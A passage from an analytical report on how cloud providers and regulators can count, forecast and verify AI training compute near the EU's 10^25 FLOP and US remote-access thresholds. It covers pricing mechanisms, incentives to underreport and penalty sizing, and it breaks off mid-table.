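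The choice of method can also change the legal result. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, while the Commission allows an error of 30% either way. A developer whose model-based estimate is 7.5 × 10^24 could honestly get 1.05 × 10^25 from the hardware method. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and average them. Their main text specifies a geometric mean and their annex a harmonic one, but the inconsistency hardly matters, since for 7.0 and 9.8 × 10^24 the two averages are 8.3 and 8.2 × 10^24. The EU lets developers choose the method, so a provider's contract should name one to make its customers' figures comparable.

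### How idle chips count under each law

For the remote-access rule, the provider multiplies 2,048 chips by 15,832 TPP per chip to get an aggregate TPP of about 32.4 million. The calculation does not include time or utilisation. Jones Day describes the trigger as "accessible computing power", and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to computing capacity.

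| Average utilisation over 100 days | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Aggregate TPP | Above the American 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never used) | 0 | No | 32.4 million | Yes |
| 20% | 3.5 × 10^24 | No | 32.4 million | Yes |
| 40% | 7.0 × 10^24 | No | 32.4 million | Yes |
| 60% | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes | 32.4 million | Yes |

Idle capacity can therefore determine whether the developer has a duty under the EU's law, but it makes no difference under the American one. To get below the American threshold, a restricted company using a foreign data centre would have to give up 1,291 of the chips, leaving 757. Even at full speed, the rental would fall far short of the 10^26 threshold in the Californian, New York and South Korean laws.

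Capacity that a customer may use but has not reserved is harder to count. For example, a restricted customer that reserves 700 H100s and can add 100 more on demand has 11.1 million TPP reserved but can access 12.7 million. Because the rule covers access, a cautious provider would count all 800 chips, or cap the account at 757 until it has a licence.

In the EU, too, a customer with a low FLOP total can still have legal duties. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The 100-day run would pass that level on its second day. According to Erben and colleagues, the developer of any general-purpose model must document the computing it used and give regulators the figure on request. So a customer training such a model with well under 10^25 FLOP should already have a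 compute estimate on file, and passing it to the provider takes little extra work.

### Which work belongs in the total

The formulas give an amount of work, but the customer still has to decide which work to include. The AI Act's preamble says that cumulative training compute covers activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

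*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, not written for any particular law, that counts nearly everything a developer spends on a project. Erben and colleagues start from the narrower principle that a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model.

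| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning | Count | Count | Count, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count |
| Abandoned trial runs | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
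| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Testing the model | Leave out if purely diagnostic | Leave out | Count, unless it only reduces risks to society |

Suppose the customer with the 100-day run also used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for abandoned trial runs. It would report 8.5 × 10^24 under the Commission's guidelines, 7.0 × 10^24 under the rules of Erben and colleagues, and 1.05 × 10^25 under those of Casper and colleagues. Only the last total is over the threshold.

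A customer subject to EU law should follow the Commission's rule for counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute when the data is reusable, because such data resembles any other dataset and an auditor would struggle to tell which model generated it. They acknowledge that the preamble's mention of synthetic data supports counting this compute. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

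Generating training data can take more compute than everything else in the total. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP used to train on it. They count both because the games were tailored to the model as it stood at the time. Language model developers are starting to use similar methods, and a customer that applied the six-times formula only to its training tokens would leave out most of the compute used to generate data.

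Abandoned runs are the hardest case. Erben and colleagues compare them to earlier published research, which helps a developer without becoming part of any one model. The Commission likewise leaves out work that helps only through lessons the developer's staff learnt. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and release the best, so a narrow rule would let them move much of a project into exempt categories. They cite DeepSeek, whose reported cost of under $6 million for its V3 model left out the teacher model. Their broader rule would be harder to game, but it would make compute a worse measure of what a model can do, since a failed run adds little to the finished product. Developers would also have to divide shared research between models, and Casper and colleagues accept that this will sometimes be unclear. A provider can avoid the dispute by asking developers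 to report abandoned runs on a separate line, so that the total follows the law and a regulator can still see how much work the developer classed as failed.

Hardware breakdowns matter much less. When a run crashes, engineers restart it from the last saved copy, so the developer loses only the work done since that copy was made. Failures every three hours lowered utilisation in Meta's Llama 3 training by an estimated 1%.

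Small items can matter more when the total is close to the threshold. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking techniques that together take less than 20% of a model's compute, arguing that thresholds tend to differ by factors of ten. But if a customer reports 9.0 × 10^24 and has left out a fifth of its real total, it has used 1.1 × 10^25, which is over a threshold of 10^25. Fine-tuning used to be small enough to ignore, and a rough estimate for Llama 3 puts it at about 1% of pre-training compute. For its R1 model, however, DeepSeek used around 20% of the compute on training after the main run.

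The schemes treat safety work differently. Casper and colleagues exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that the count doesn't discourage it, but the developer must be able to justify the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption because safety training often makes a model more capable. The Commission leaves out evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but counts any training that changes the parameters.

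### When a customer knows it will cross

The EU's two-week notice period can start when a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold. Developers learn this gradually, and Erben and colleagues divide the process into six points.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | The most compute it could have, and an approximate model size |
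| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | The model's design and roughly how much data it will use |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Estimates based on small test runs |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips assigned to it |
| Start of training | First day | Measured speed and utilisation |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | The actual total |

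They recommend notification when the developer commits resources to the main training run. By then it has tested its design on a smaller scale and chosen its chips, so it can estimate the total computing with confidence. It has also not yet spent most of the money or computing. Notice at the planning stage would give regulators more time, but many of the reported models would probably change or never exist. Notice at the end of training would be accurate but too late for any precautions during the run.

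Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the total compute before the main training run starts and notify if they can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. Because they have two weeks to notify, a developer that finishes its estimate three days before the run starts could notify as late as about the eleventh day of training.

Erben and colleagues place the commitment of resources days to two weeks before training in their table, but three to four weeks before in their summary. A provider should therefore tie its reporting deadline to the commitment itself, such as the customer's internal approval of the run, and not to a fixed number of days. Signing the cloud contract is a poor substitute because customers worried about a shortage often reserve chips at the planning stage. A large reservation shows that the customer could cross the threshold,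 but not that it has decided to.

Some customers will cross the threshold without having planned to. At 40% utilisation, the 2,048 chips add 7.0 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so the model would reach 10^25 after about 143 days. If the customer extends its rental from 100 days to 150 to continue training the same model, it knows it will cross when it approves the extension, and the notice period starts then. The provider also sees the extension, but can't see whether the customer will use it for the same model.

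A model's total can also keep growing after release. The Commission treats later development by the same developer as part of the same model, and expects developers below the threshold to keep tracking their totals. If a model is released at 7.0 × 10^24 and its developer adds 5 × 10^23 a month through further training, it would reach 10^25 in six months. With continual training, there is no single main run to approve. Erben and colleagues suggest developers give notice when they commit to a training programme they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

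### A short reporting form

Most cloud customers will never need to report training compute. An H100 running at full speed needs about 2.8 million hours to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 16-bit numbers, and half that on 8-bit numbers. A customer that rents fewer hours than its number format requires cannot cross the threshold on that contract alone, though it might with computing from elsewhere. The 100-day rental comes to 4.9 million chip-hours, so the provider should ask that customer about its training compute.

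The form below draws on the information that Erben and colleagues expect a developer to have when it commits resources, and on Casper and colleagues' call for itemised accounts. The example entries use the same rental as before.

| Field | Unit | Example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the customer can use | Number and type | 2,048 H100s | Provider |
| Aggregate TPP | TPP | 32.4 million | Provider |
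| Rental period | Days, with dates | 100 days | Provider |
| Number format | Bits | 16 | Customer |
| Expected idle time | Chip-days | 40,960 (20 days for all chips) | Customer |
| Average utilisation, including idle time | Percent, with low and high cases | 40% (30–55%) | Customer |
| Training compute on these chips | FLOP, with low and high cases | 7.0 × 10^24 (5.3 × 10^24 to 9.6 × 10^24) | Calculated |
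| Other compute for the same model | FLOP, item by item | 1.5 × 10^24 for synthetic data | Customer |
| Total for the model | FLOP, with low and high cases | 8.5 × 10^24 (6.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25) | Calculated |
| Abandoned runs, outside the total | FLOP | 2.0 × 10^24 | Customer |
| Resources committed; training starts | Dates | Ten days apart | Customer |
| This report; next update | Dates | One month apart | Customer |

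The figures have two significant digits because the Commission asks for two in a notification, and more digits would imply a precision that nobody has. The form has no fields for parameter or token counts, so a customer can complete it without describing its model to a possible competitor. The form still reveals the scale of the customer's work, and some customers will object to the line on computing done elsewhere.

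This customer's central estimate is under 10^25, but in the high case, with no idle days and 55% utilisation, it would cross that threshold. The form should require the customer to state what would lead to the high case and when it will know whether that will happen. A range that is blank or too wide to be useful is not really a forecast. Filling in the form does not count as notifying the Commission.

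After training starts, the customer should replace the forecast with measured figures each month, listing the compute it has used separately from what it still expects to use. It should report early if it adds chips or days, changes the number format, starts another round of training on the same model or moves outside its stated utilisation range. For example, the customer might find after 30 days that it has averaged 55% utilisation and used 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it expects to continue at that rate, the model will finish at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, including the synthetic data. The customer then has two weeks from that finding to notify the Commission, even though the model is still more than a month away from the threshold.

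## Pricing forecasts and idle capacity, and how a legal threshold upsets it

A fully completed reporting form can still contain a poor forecast. When a forecast triggers no legal duty, a provider can use pricing to get a fairly honest one, by charging customers more if their forecasts are wrong. This stops working near a legal threshold, because some customers save more by staying under it than a wrong forecast could add to their cloud bill.

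### What a provider can infer from a reservation

Suppose a provider charges $2 for each GPU-hour a customer reserves, used or not, and $5 for each extra hour the customer buys when it runs short. Reserving one more hour costs the customer the lower price, r, for certain. It saves the higher price, p, only if demand turns out to exceed the reservation. The customer should therefore keep adding hours until

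p × probability that demand exceeds the reservation = r

This means the probability that demand fits within the reservation is 1 − r/p. With r = $2 and p = $5, it is 0.6, so the customer reserves the amount that its demand has a 60% chance of not exceeding. Textbooks call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

Suppose the customer expects to need between 1 and 2 million GPU-hours, with every amount in that range equally likely. It reserves 1.6 million hours and expects to pay $3.6 million in total. If it reserved 2 million, it would pay $4.0 million, and if it reserved only 1 million, it would expect to pay $4.5 million. The provider doesn't need to trust the customer, because the customer expects to pay more if it reserves too much or too little.

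However, the provider learns only one point on the customer's forecast. A customer certain to need 1.6 million hours would make the same reservation as one that might need anything up to 2.67 million. The provider also can't tell from the reservation what the customer has ordered elsewhere or what the work is for.

The percentile also depends on market conditions. If the customer can resell unused hours, or get a refund of s dollars for each, the formula becomes (p − r) / (p − s). The same customer, with the same honest forecast, could make any of these reservations:

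| Situation | Percentile | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hours cost $5 | 60th | 1.6 million hours |
| Shortage: no extra hours on sale, and each missing hour costs the customer $20 in lost work | 90th | 1.9 million hours |
| Glut: extra hours cost $2.50 | 20th | 1.2 million hours |
| Extra hours cost $5, and the customer gets $1 back for each unused hour | 75th | 1.75 million hours |

According to TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle*, GPU prices were rising in 2026 for the first time since Amazon launched its rental computing service in 2006. Part of any increase in reservations that year may therefore reflect prices rather than need, and a provider that compares them with the previous year's has to allow for this.

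### Run-time limits on supercomputers

Supercomputer centres have been an extreme case of this for years. Users must state a maximum run time, or walltime, for each job, and the scheduler stops the job when that time is up, which can destroy all the work done so far. Asking for too much time does the user little harm, though the job may wait longer because the scheduler cannot fit it into a short gap between other jobs. In the formula, r is close to zero and p is the value of the whole job, so the user should state a time near the top of the possible range.

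Users seem to request much more time than their jobs need. *SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) examined the log of Theta, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory on which 1,827 users ran 540,503 jobs between 2017 and 2023. The median job ran for about 36.5% of the time its user had requested. On MetaCentrum, the Czech national computing grid, which logged more than 10 million jobs in 2023, the median was about 3.5%.

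Replacing users' run-time requests with software predictions makes things worse unless the software is very cautious. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 35 million jobs from the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and the American supercomputer Eagle. If the schedulers had used the predictions as limits, they would have stopped between 31% and 45% of jobs too early. A more cautious rule reduced that to below 1% and still removed 20% to 26% of the excess time. The rule halves a user's request only when the predicted run time is less than a tenth of it, and adds a margin for unfamiliar jobs.

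An inflated walltime isn't really a lie, since the form asks for a maximum. A cloud provider that cuts off work at the customer's declared need will also receive maximums. If it wants a forecast, it should ask for expected use and an upper limit separately, and cut off work only at the limit.

A provider could also adjust each customer's figure according to its track record. Xu and colleagues do something like this by adding a safety margin to each prediction, based on both the software's past errors on that user's jobs and its errors on everyone's. With their settings, the user's own history counts for three-quarters of the margin when there are 30 relevant past errors. But the average error on a user's jobs in the earlier part of the log correlated only weakly (0.17) with the error on that user's later jobs, so a provider shouldn't put much weight on a short record.

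Paying a bonus for accurate forecasts is riskier. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2022), who study project planning, warn that people may respond to such a bonus by inflating their estimates and then stretching the work to match. A cloud customer could likewise forecast too many hours and leave its machines running to reach that number, so the provider would be rewarding waste.

### Menus and minimum commitments

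Most large providers offer customers a choice of prices, and the choice itself carries information. Here is an invented menu:

| Plan | Fixed fee | Price per GPU-hour | Cheapest for a customer that expects to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | $4 | Less than 1 million hours |
| B | $1 million | $3 | 1 to 2 million hours |
| C | $3 million | $2 | More than 2 million hours |

A customer that expects to use 2.5 million hours pays $8 million under plan C and $10 million under plan A. If it chose C but used only 500,000 hours, it would pay $4 million instead of the $2 million plan A would have charged. Each bill rises linearly with use, so a customer that would use the same hours under any plan chooses based on the average of its forecast. The provider can therefore infer a range for that average from the customer's choice of plan, whereas it can infer a percentile of the forecast from the size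 of a reservation.

Bergemann and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services*, prove that a provider with no competitors earns the most from a menu in which higher forecasts bring a larger fixed payment and a lower price per unit. In their worked example, customers' forecasts lie on a scale from 1 to 2. A customer at 1.25 pays two and a half times the provider's cost for each unit, and a customer at 1.5 pays one and a half times the cost. A customer at 2 pays only the cost, so the provider's profit on that customer comes from the fixed payment. Customers who forecast high and then need little do worse than if they had forecast low, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate.

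The fixed payment can also come later. In a committed-spend contract, the customer promises to spend a minimum amount over a period in return for a discount. This is a form of take-or-pay, since the customer owes the minimum even if it uses less. Bergemann and Wang find that committed spend is the better form when paying early is costly for the customer, as it is for a startup short of cash.

These contracts give a provider less information than they might seem to. Bergemann and Wang assume that the forecast doesn't affect the provider's cost of serving the customer, so in their model the menu only sorts customers by how much they will pay. Commitments are usually in money and can cover all of a provider's services, so a promise to spend $10 million might mean GPUs, storage or databases. A provider that needs to count compute should write the commitment in GPU-hours for each type of chip.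 When customers can buy computing on a spot market, where prices float and nobody commits, the best menu may offer the smallest customers nothing better than the spot price, so they sign no commitment and reveal nothing in advance.

### Paying customers to hand back idle chips

Once a customer has signed a take-or-pay contract, it gains nothing by admitting that some of its chips are idle, and it may fear losing them. Alibaba has dealt with this fear internally. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 155,410 GPUs that Alibaba rents to 81 of its departments. The departments keep spare chips for daily peaks, breakdowns and special events, and this idle reserve peaks at about 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. Under a mechanism called Standby, a department can release idle GPUs and take them back when it needs them. In the meantime, Alibaba runs cheaper,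 interruptible jobs on them. With Standby and a scheduler that limits the work lost to interruptions, Alibaba raised the share of its GPUs allocated to jobs from 68% to 93%.

An outside customer would probably want money as well as the right to take its chips back. How much a provider can afford to pay depends on what it can sell the released hours for. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) models a provider that sells spare capacity for work that can wait, and assumes that buyers' valuations are spread evenly between zero and the price of immediate service. If spare capacity is plentiful, such a provider earns the most by charging half the immediate price, which would be $2.50 for the $5 hours above. A provider that refunded $1 for each released hour would then gain if it resold more than 40% of those hours.

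The refund also changes how much customers reserve. In the earlier table, a refund of $1 per unused hour moves the customer from the 60th percentile to the 75th, or from 1.6 to 1.75 million hours. The provider gets better information about idle chips but a more inflated forecast. At a refund of $2, customers could reserve any amount without risk. The refund should therefore stay well below the reserved price, and the provider should plan capacity using the adjusted percentile.

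Paying for long releases is also better than paying for short ones. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of traffic to less popular AI models and released a model's GPUs whenever the model had received no request for 60 seconds. This freed 47.8% of the GPU time. The median idle stretch lasted only 62 seconds, but stretches of more than an hour contained 59% of the freed time. The original user woke each chip about 99 times a day. A provider that paid only for releases of at least an hour would get more than half of the freed time without most of these interruptions.

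The provider should pay customers for the chips they release, not for reporting that chips are idle. It can put other work on a released chip, whereas a report of idleness depends on how somebody measured it. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, where the standard monitoring tool can show 100% utilisation when a job is using only one of the chip's 108 processors. Rewarding high utilisation has the same weakness. When a search company promised dedicated machines to users who kept them about 80% busy, some users ran empty loops to raise the figure.

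Published figures for idle GPUs vary a lot, partly because they describe different things. Cast AI collected the data for its 5% average, cited earlier, before the companies switched on its automation software. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) cites a review with a much higher range and uses Alibaba's public log to count jobs that received GPUs but never became ready to run.

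| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation in companies' clusters on three American clouds | 5% | Cast AI |
| Utilisation in production clusters at Alibaba, Microsoft and others | 25–50% | Review cited by Zhang and Liao |
| Median processor utilisation of Alibaba's live services | 6% | Li and colleagues |
| Job records at Alibaba with enough GPUs that never became ready | 52.7% | Zhang and Liao |
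| GPU time freed between requests, waiting 60 or 30 seconds | 47.8% or 52.6% | *ModelLess* |

These figures are weak evidence about the customers that a training threshold affects. In Zhang and Liao's sample, about 92% of training jobs became ready, compared with 42% of jobs that run a finished model on large batches of data. Li and colleagues' log leaves out the largest training runs, which usually take place on dedicated clusters. The idle capacity in these studies comes mostly from inference, where demand rises and falls with the time of day.

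### Sharing rules that need no prices

Teams inside one organisation often share chips without paying market prices, and engineers have designed rules under which a team gains nothing by exaggerating its needs. The best known is max-min fairness. Each team gets an equal share, and the scheduler divides whatever a team doesn't need among the others. Suppose three teams share 12 GPUs and need 2, 4 and 10. They get 2, 4 and 6. If the third team claims to need 20, it still gets 6. If the second team claims to need 10, it gets 5, one of which it can't use.

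Dominant resource fairness extends this to jobs that need several resources, such as GPUs and ordinary processor cores. It compares each team's largest share of any single resource. In a cluster with 100 GPUs and 1,000 cores, the training team's jobs might each need one GPU and five cores, while the data team's jobs need only cores. The scheduler gives the training team two-thirds of the GPUs, with the cores to run them, and the data team two-thirds of the cores. If the training team claims to need ten cores per job, it gets only 50 GPUs and can run 50 jobs instead of 66.

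These guarantees are weaker when needs change over time. Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) point out in *Karma* that max-min fairness is proof against false reports only if each user's demand stays constant. A team that gives up its share on Monday gets nothing for it on Tuesday, when it may need more than its share, so it has little reason to report idle capacity. Karma is one of several schemes that use credits to solve this. In the type of scheme that *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes, users gain credits when others borrow the resources they have donated and lose credits when they borrow. An honest report of idle capacity can therefore earn credits that the user can spend later.

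*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) applies similar ideas to a cloud provider that accepts or rejects requests as they arrive and sets a charge for each one it accepts. If customers receive only what they ask for, both overstating and understating their needs can hurt them. A customer that understates how long its job will take, or how much capacity it needs, still pays but doesn't get a finished job.

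A customer facing a legal threshold can get around this condition by ordering and paying for all the capacity it needs, then underreporting its training compute. This is possible because the provider delivers chip-hours, while the threshold is measured in FLOP. Since the order was accurate, no pricing rule based on orders will detect the false report.

### The threshold as a notch

In economics, a notch is a sudden jump in cost at a particular quantity. The EU's training threshold creates one because the duties for models with systemic risk all begin at 10^25 FLOP.

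Suppose these duties cost a customer K = $2 million, however far above the line it goes, and that each GPU-hour is worth v = $1 more to the customer than it costs. Both figures are invented. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, a model reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 7.0 million GPU-hours. A customer that needs x hours more than that can use them all and gain v × x, but it then has to pay K. It does better by stopping at the line whenever

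x < K / v

With these figures, K / v is 2 million hours, so every customer whose real need is between 7.0 and 9.0 million hours gains by staying under the threshold.

| Real need (GPU-hours) | Gain if it uses everything and complies | Gain if it uses only 7.0 million hours | Gain if it uses everything and reports less, before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 million | $5.5 million | $7.0 million | $7.5 million |
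| 8.0 million | $6.0 million | $7.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 9.0 million | $7.0 million | $7.0 million | $9.0 million |
| 10.0 million | $8.0 million | $7.0 million | $10.0 million |

More customers will cut back their computing to stay under the threshold when compliance is expensive or the computing isn't very valuable. At a net value of $0.25 an hour, cutting back would make sense for customers needing up to 8 million hours above the threshold. At $10 an hour, it would make sense only for those needing up to 200,000. A leading developer with a valuable product will therefore probably comply, while a developer with a marginal project close to the threshold will cut back. If many do, regulators will see bunching, an unusual number of models just under 10^25 operations.

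A developer that needs 8.0 million hours for a model may legally use only 7.0 million. Its report is then true and matches the provider's bill. The regulator loses oversight of a model that would otherwise have been larger, but that results from where legislators set the threshold. A developer that uses 8.0 million hours on a model and reports the compute of 7.0 million has made a false report, even though the number on the form may be the same.

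A developer between these cases could honestly estimate a figure on either side of the threshold. Nine million hours at 40% utilisation comes to about 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. The range in which customers have a reason to stay under the threshold is therefore no wider than the permitted error. A provider that sees an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP should ask how the customer chose its method and utilisation before suspecting a lie.

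The option of using less computing also affects how large a penalty is needed to deter lying. A developer that needs 8.0 million hours can get $7.0 million honestly by cutting back, so it gains $1 million by lying. One that needs 10.0 million gains $2 million, since its best honest choice is to comply. The gain from lying is the smaller of v × x and K, and the expected penalty has to exceed it. This gain is smallest just above the threshold and never exceeds the cost of compliance.

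The notch also makes the reservation formula unreliable. A customer that plans to stop at 7.0 million hours will reserve no more than that. A provider that treats the reservation as the 60th percentile of demand will underestimate how much the customer would use if the law changed or compliance became cheaper. Raising the price of extra hours won't correct the estimate, because the customer doesn't intend to buy any.

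The American remote-access rule creates a similar notch in the number of chips. At $1 an hour, a chip that runs all year is worth $8,760 to a restricted company, so a licence costing $2 million a year would be worth getting only for at least 229 extra chips. A company that needed between 758 and 985 H100s would do better to stay at 757. BIS can refuse the licence, and going over would then cost the company the whole rental, so companies with much larger needs would stay at 757 too. Releasing idle chips on Standby terms would probably not bring a customer under this threshold, because the customer could take them back and so would still have access to them.

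### Why the provider cannot price the notch away

A provider might try paying customers to cross the threshold openly. A customer that needs 8.0 million hours would require $1 million, the difference between the cost of complying and the cost of stopping at the threshold. A customer that needs 7.1 million would require $1.9 million. If the provider earns $0.50 per hour, it would make only $500,000 on the first customer's extra million hours and $50,000 on the second's extra 100,000. It would profit only from customers that need more than about 8.3 million hours, and it can't identify them because it doesn't know how much each customer really needs. Customers that need 10 million hours, and would have complied anyway, would also ask for the money.

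A surcharge for going over the forecast works no better. A customer that cuts back never goes over. A customer that misreports its training compute still buys exactly the hours it forecast, so its bill doesn't reveal the false report.

The provider's profit depends on how much computing it sells. If the customer needing 8.0 million hours cuts back, the provider loses $500,000, but if the customer uses all those hours and reports fewer, the provider loses nothing. The provider usually hasn't broken the law in that case either, because the training laws bind the developer. This doesn't show that providers tolerate false reports, but a regulator shouldn't assume that they have a commercial reason to prevent them.

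Strict terms can also drive customers away. In Bergemann and Wang's model, no customer signs a contract that leaves it worse off than buying on the spot market. A provider can add burdensome reporting terms, or charge for vague answers, only until the customer would do better to leave. Long commitments make leaving harder, but the UK's competition authority began investigating them in 2023 over concern that they lock customers in. If a law required the same reports from customers of every provider, customers would gain much less by moving.

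### Rewards for disclosure

Providers can reward customers for being open about a model that may cross the threshold, most obviously with discounts, priority for scarce chips or help with the legal filings. These rewards have quite different effects on over-reporting.

A discount that covers the whole cost of compliance, K, is expensive. At $2 an hour, 8.0 million hours cost $16 million, so a 2% discount would be worth $320,000, or about a sixth of K, and covering all of K would take 12.5%. Customers far below the threshold would also want the discount. If a provider gives it to anyone who declares a large training run, a customer planning to use 5 million hours has a reason to declare 8 million and later explain that its plans changed. The false declaration creates no legal duties because it goes only to the provider.

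During a shortage, priority attracts even more false claims than a discount, because a place at the front of the queue can be worth more than a few per cent off the bill. A provider that gives priority to declared large runs will fill its records with projects that were never going to happen, and these false alarms would take up the time of staff who are supposed to review real cases. A take-or-pay commitment for the declared hours would deter many of these claims, but also honest customers who aren't sure of their plans.

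Help with filings has neither problem. A provider can give a customer certified records of chip-hours, readings that help it measure utilisation, and a draft of the compute estimate. If this cuts the cost of compliance from $2 million to $1.5 million, the range of usage over which customers have a reason to stay under the threshold shrinks from 2 million chip-hours to 1.5 million. A customer below the threshold has nothing to file, so it gains nothing by pretending to be above it. The savings may be modest, because the EU's duties to test a model and reduce its risks probably cost much more than the paperwork.

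A provider can also reward customers for reporting completely, whatever total they report. For example, it could offer a $20,000 credit to each customer that returns its monthly update on time and explains any change from the last one. A customer using 3 million hours would get the same credit as one using 8 million, so the credit gives neither a reason to change its figure. The credit is far too small to overcome K, but it should reduce the number of blank and careless forms, which would make deliberate evasion easier to notice.

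### Using evidence in place of payments

If payments are too weak to make truthful reporting a customer's best choice, a provider or regulator can rely on checking. Economists call information partially verifiable if whoever collects it can detect some false reports but not others. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2018) examines how much checking a rule needs to get truthful reports without payments. A rule achieves this if every possible lie is either detectable or of no benefit to the person telling it.

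A government that auctions licences to sell goods in various cities, for example, can check that a winning company has enough stock. This stops companies from overbidding, but they can still bid too low. When each company wants only one particular set of cities, any rule that payments could enforce can be enforced with this check instead. The check is no longer enough when companies would accept two or more different sets. Limited checking can therefore be enough if it catches the lies that people have a reason to tell.

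A legal compute threshold puts duties on customers above it, and all customers would prefer to avoid those duties. A customer below the threshold has no reason to claim to be above it, so the provider needs to check only claims to be below it. If customers above the threshold got discounts or priority, customers below it would have a reason to claim to be above it, and the provider would have to check both kinds of claim.

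Because checks on compute are imprecise, the revelation principle may fail. Economists can normally rely on this principle, which says that anything a designer can achieve with a complicated questionnaire, the designer can also achieve by asking people for the facts and making it best for them to answer truthfully. According to *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), Green and Laffont were the first to note, in 1986, that the principle can fail when reports are partially verifiable. They also identified a condition under which it still holds, called the nested range condition, which requires that if a person of type A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can also pass as C.

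Suppose a provider can detect any report that understates a customer's use by more than 20%, and nothing smaller. A customer using 8.4 million hours can pass as one using 6.8 million, and a customer using 6.8 million can pass as one using 5.5 million. But the customer using 8.4 million can't pass as one using 5.5 million, so the nested range condition fails. If the provider examines only customers that report more than 7.0 million hours, a customer using up to 8.75 million can avoid examination by understating its use.

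The provider could instead examine everyone who reports more than 5.6 million hours, which is 80% of the legal threshold of 7.0 million. No customer above the threshold can then report a figure low enough to avoid examination without being detected. A customer using 6.5 million hours can avoid examination by reporting 5.5 million, which is false but harmless, since it has no legal duty. The provider examines exactly the customers above the threshold, but only because those using between 5.6 and 7.0 million hours underreport. If they told the truth, it would examine them too.

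A provider that also uses these reports to plan capacity would then be working with false numbers. It can avoid this by keeping the burden of the examination low for customers who really are below the threshold, so that they have no reason to underreport. Calculating the best possible rule is unlikely to be worthwhile. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that, when the revelation principle doesn't hold, finding this rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of cases grows. This is true even when there are only two outcomes, such as a duty applying or not, and everyone wants the same one.

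The kind of evidence matters as well as its precision. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) covers evidence that people can hide but not fabricate, which satisfies Green and Laffont's condition. A tamper-resistant log of how fast a system processed its training data would be evidence of this kind, because the customer could refuse to hand it over but couldn't invent a better one.

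A provider could use such logs by treating any customer whose contract is large enough to reach the threshold as above it until the customer's records show otherwise. The earlier customer with 2,048 H100s for 100 days could rebut this presumption by showing that it averaged 40% utilization, and it would gain nothing by withholding its log. The presumption would burden customers who use their chips for inference, because they have no training log and would need other evidence that they stayed below the threshold, such as a record of the requests they served.

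*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) contains a revelation principle for repeated dealings under partial verification, with the caveat that it concerns what people know privately, not whether anyone can observe what they do. A provider might therefore get a customer to report its total computing use honestly and still not know which model the chips were training.

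## Making an honest report cheaper than silence or a false one

Prices and rewards cannot make an honest report the best choice for every customer near a legal threshold, but penalties can make silence or a false report less attractive. The size of the penalties needed depends mostly on how likely customers think they are to be caught.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a customer has trained a model that is over the threshold. If it reports this, it pays the cost of compliance, K. If it stays silent or reports a lower figure, somebody finds out with probability p, and the customer then has to comply anyway and pay a penalty, F. If nobody finds out, it pays nothing. Reporting is at least as cheap as hiding when

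K ≤ p × (K + F)

which is the same as

F ≥ K × (1 − p) / p

If the chance of detection is 20%, the customer is four times as likely to escape detection as to be caught, so F must be at least four times K. With the earlier invented figure of $2 million for K, F must be at least $8 million.

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that makes reporting as cheap as hiding |
|---|---|
| 5% | $38 million |
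| 10% | $18 million |
| 20% | $8 million |
| 50% | $2 million |
| 80% | $0.5 million |

Rearranging the formula gives K / (K + F) as the chance of detection needed for a fine of F to be large enough. If K is $2 million (or €2 million in the EU), the chance needed differs greatly between the legal maximum fines.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
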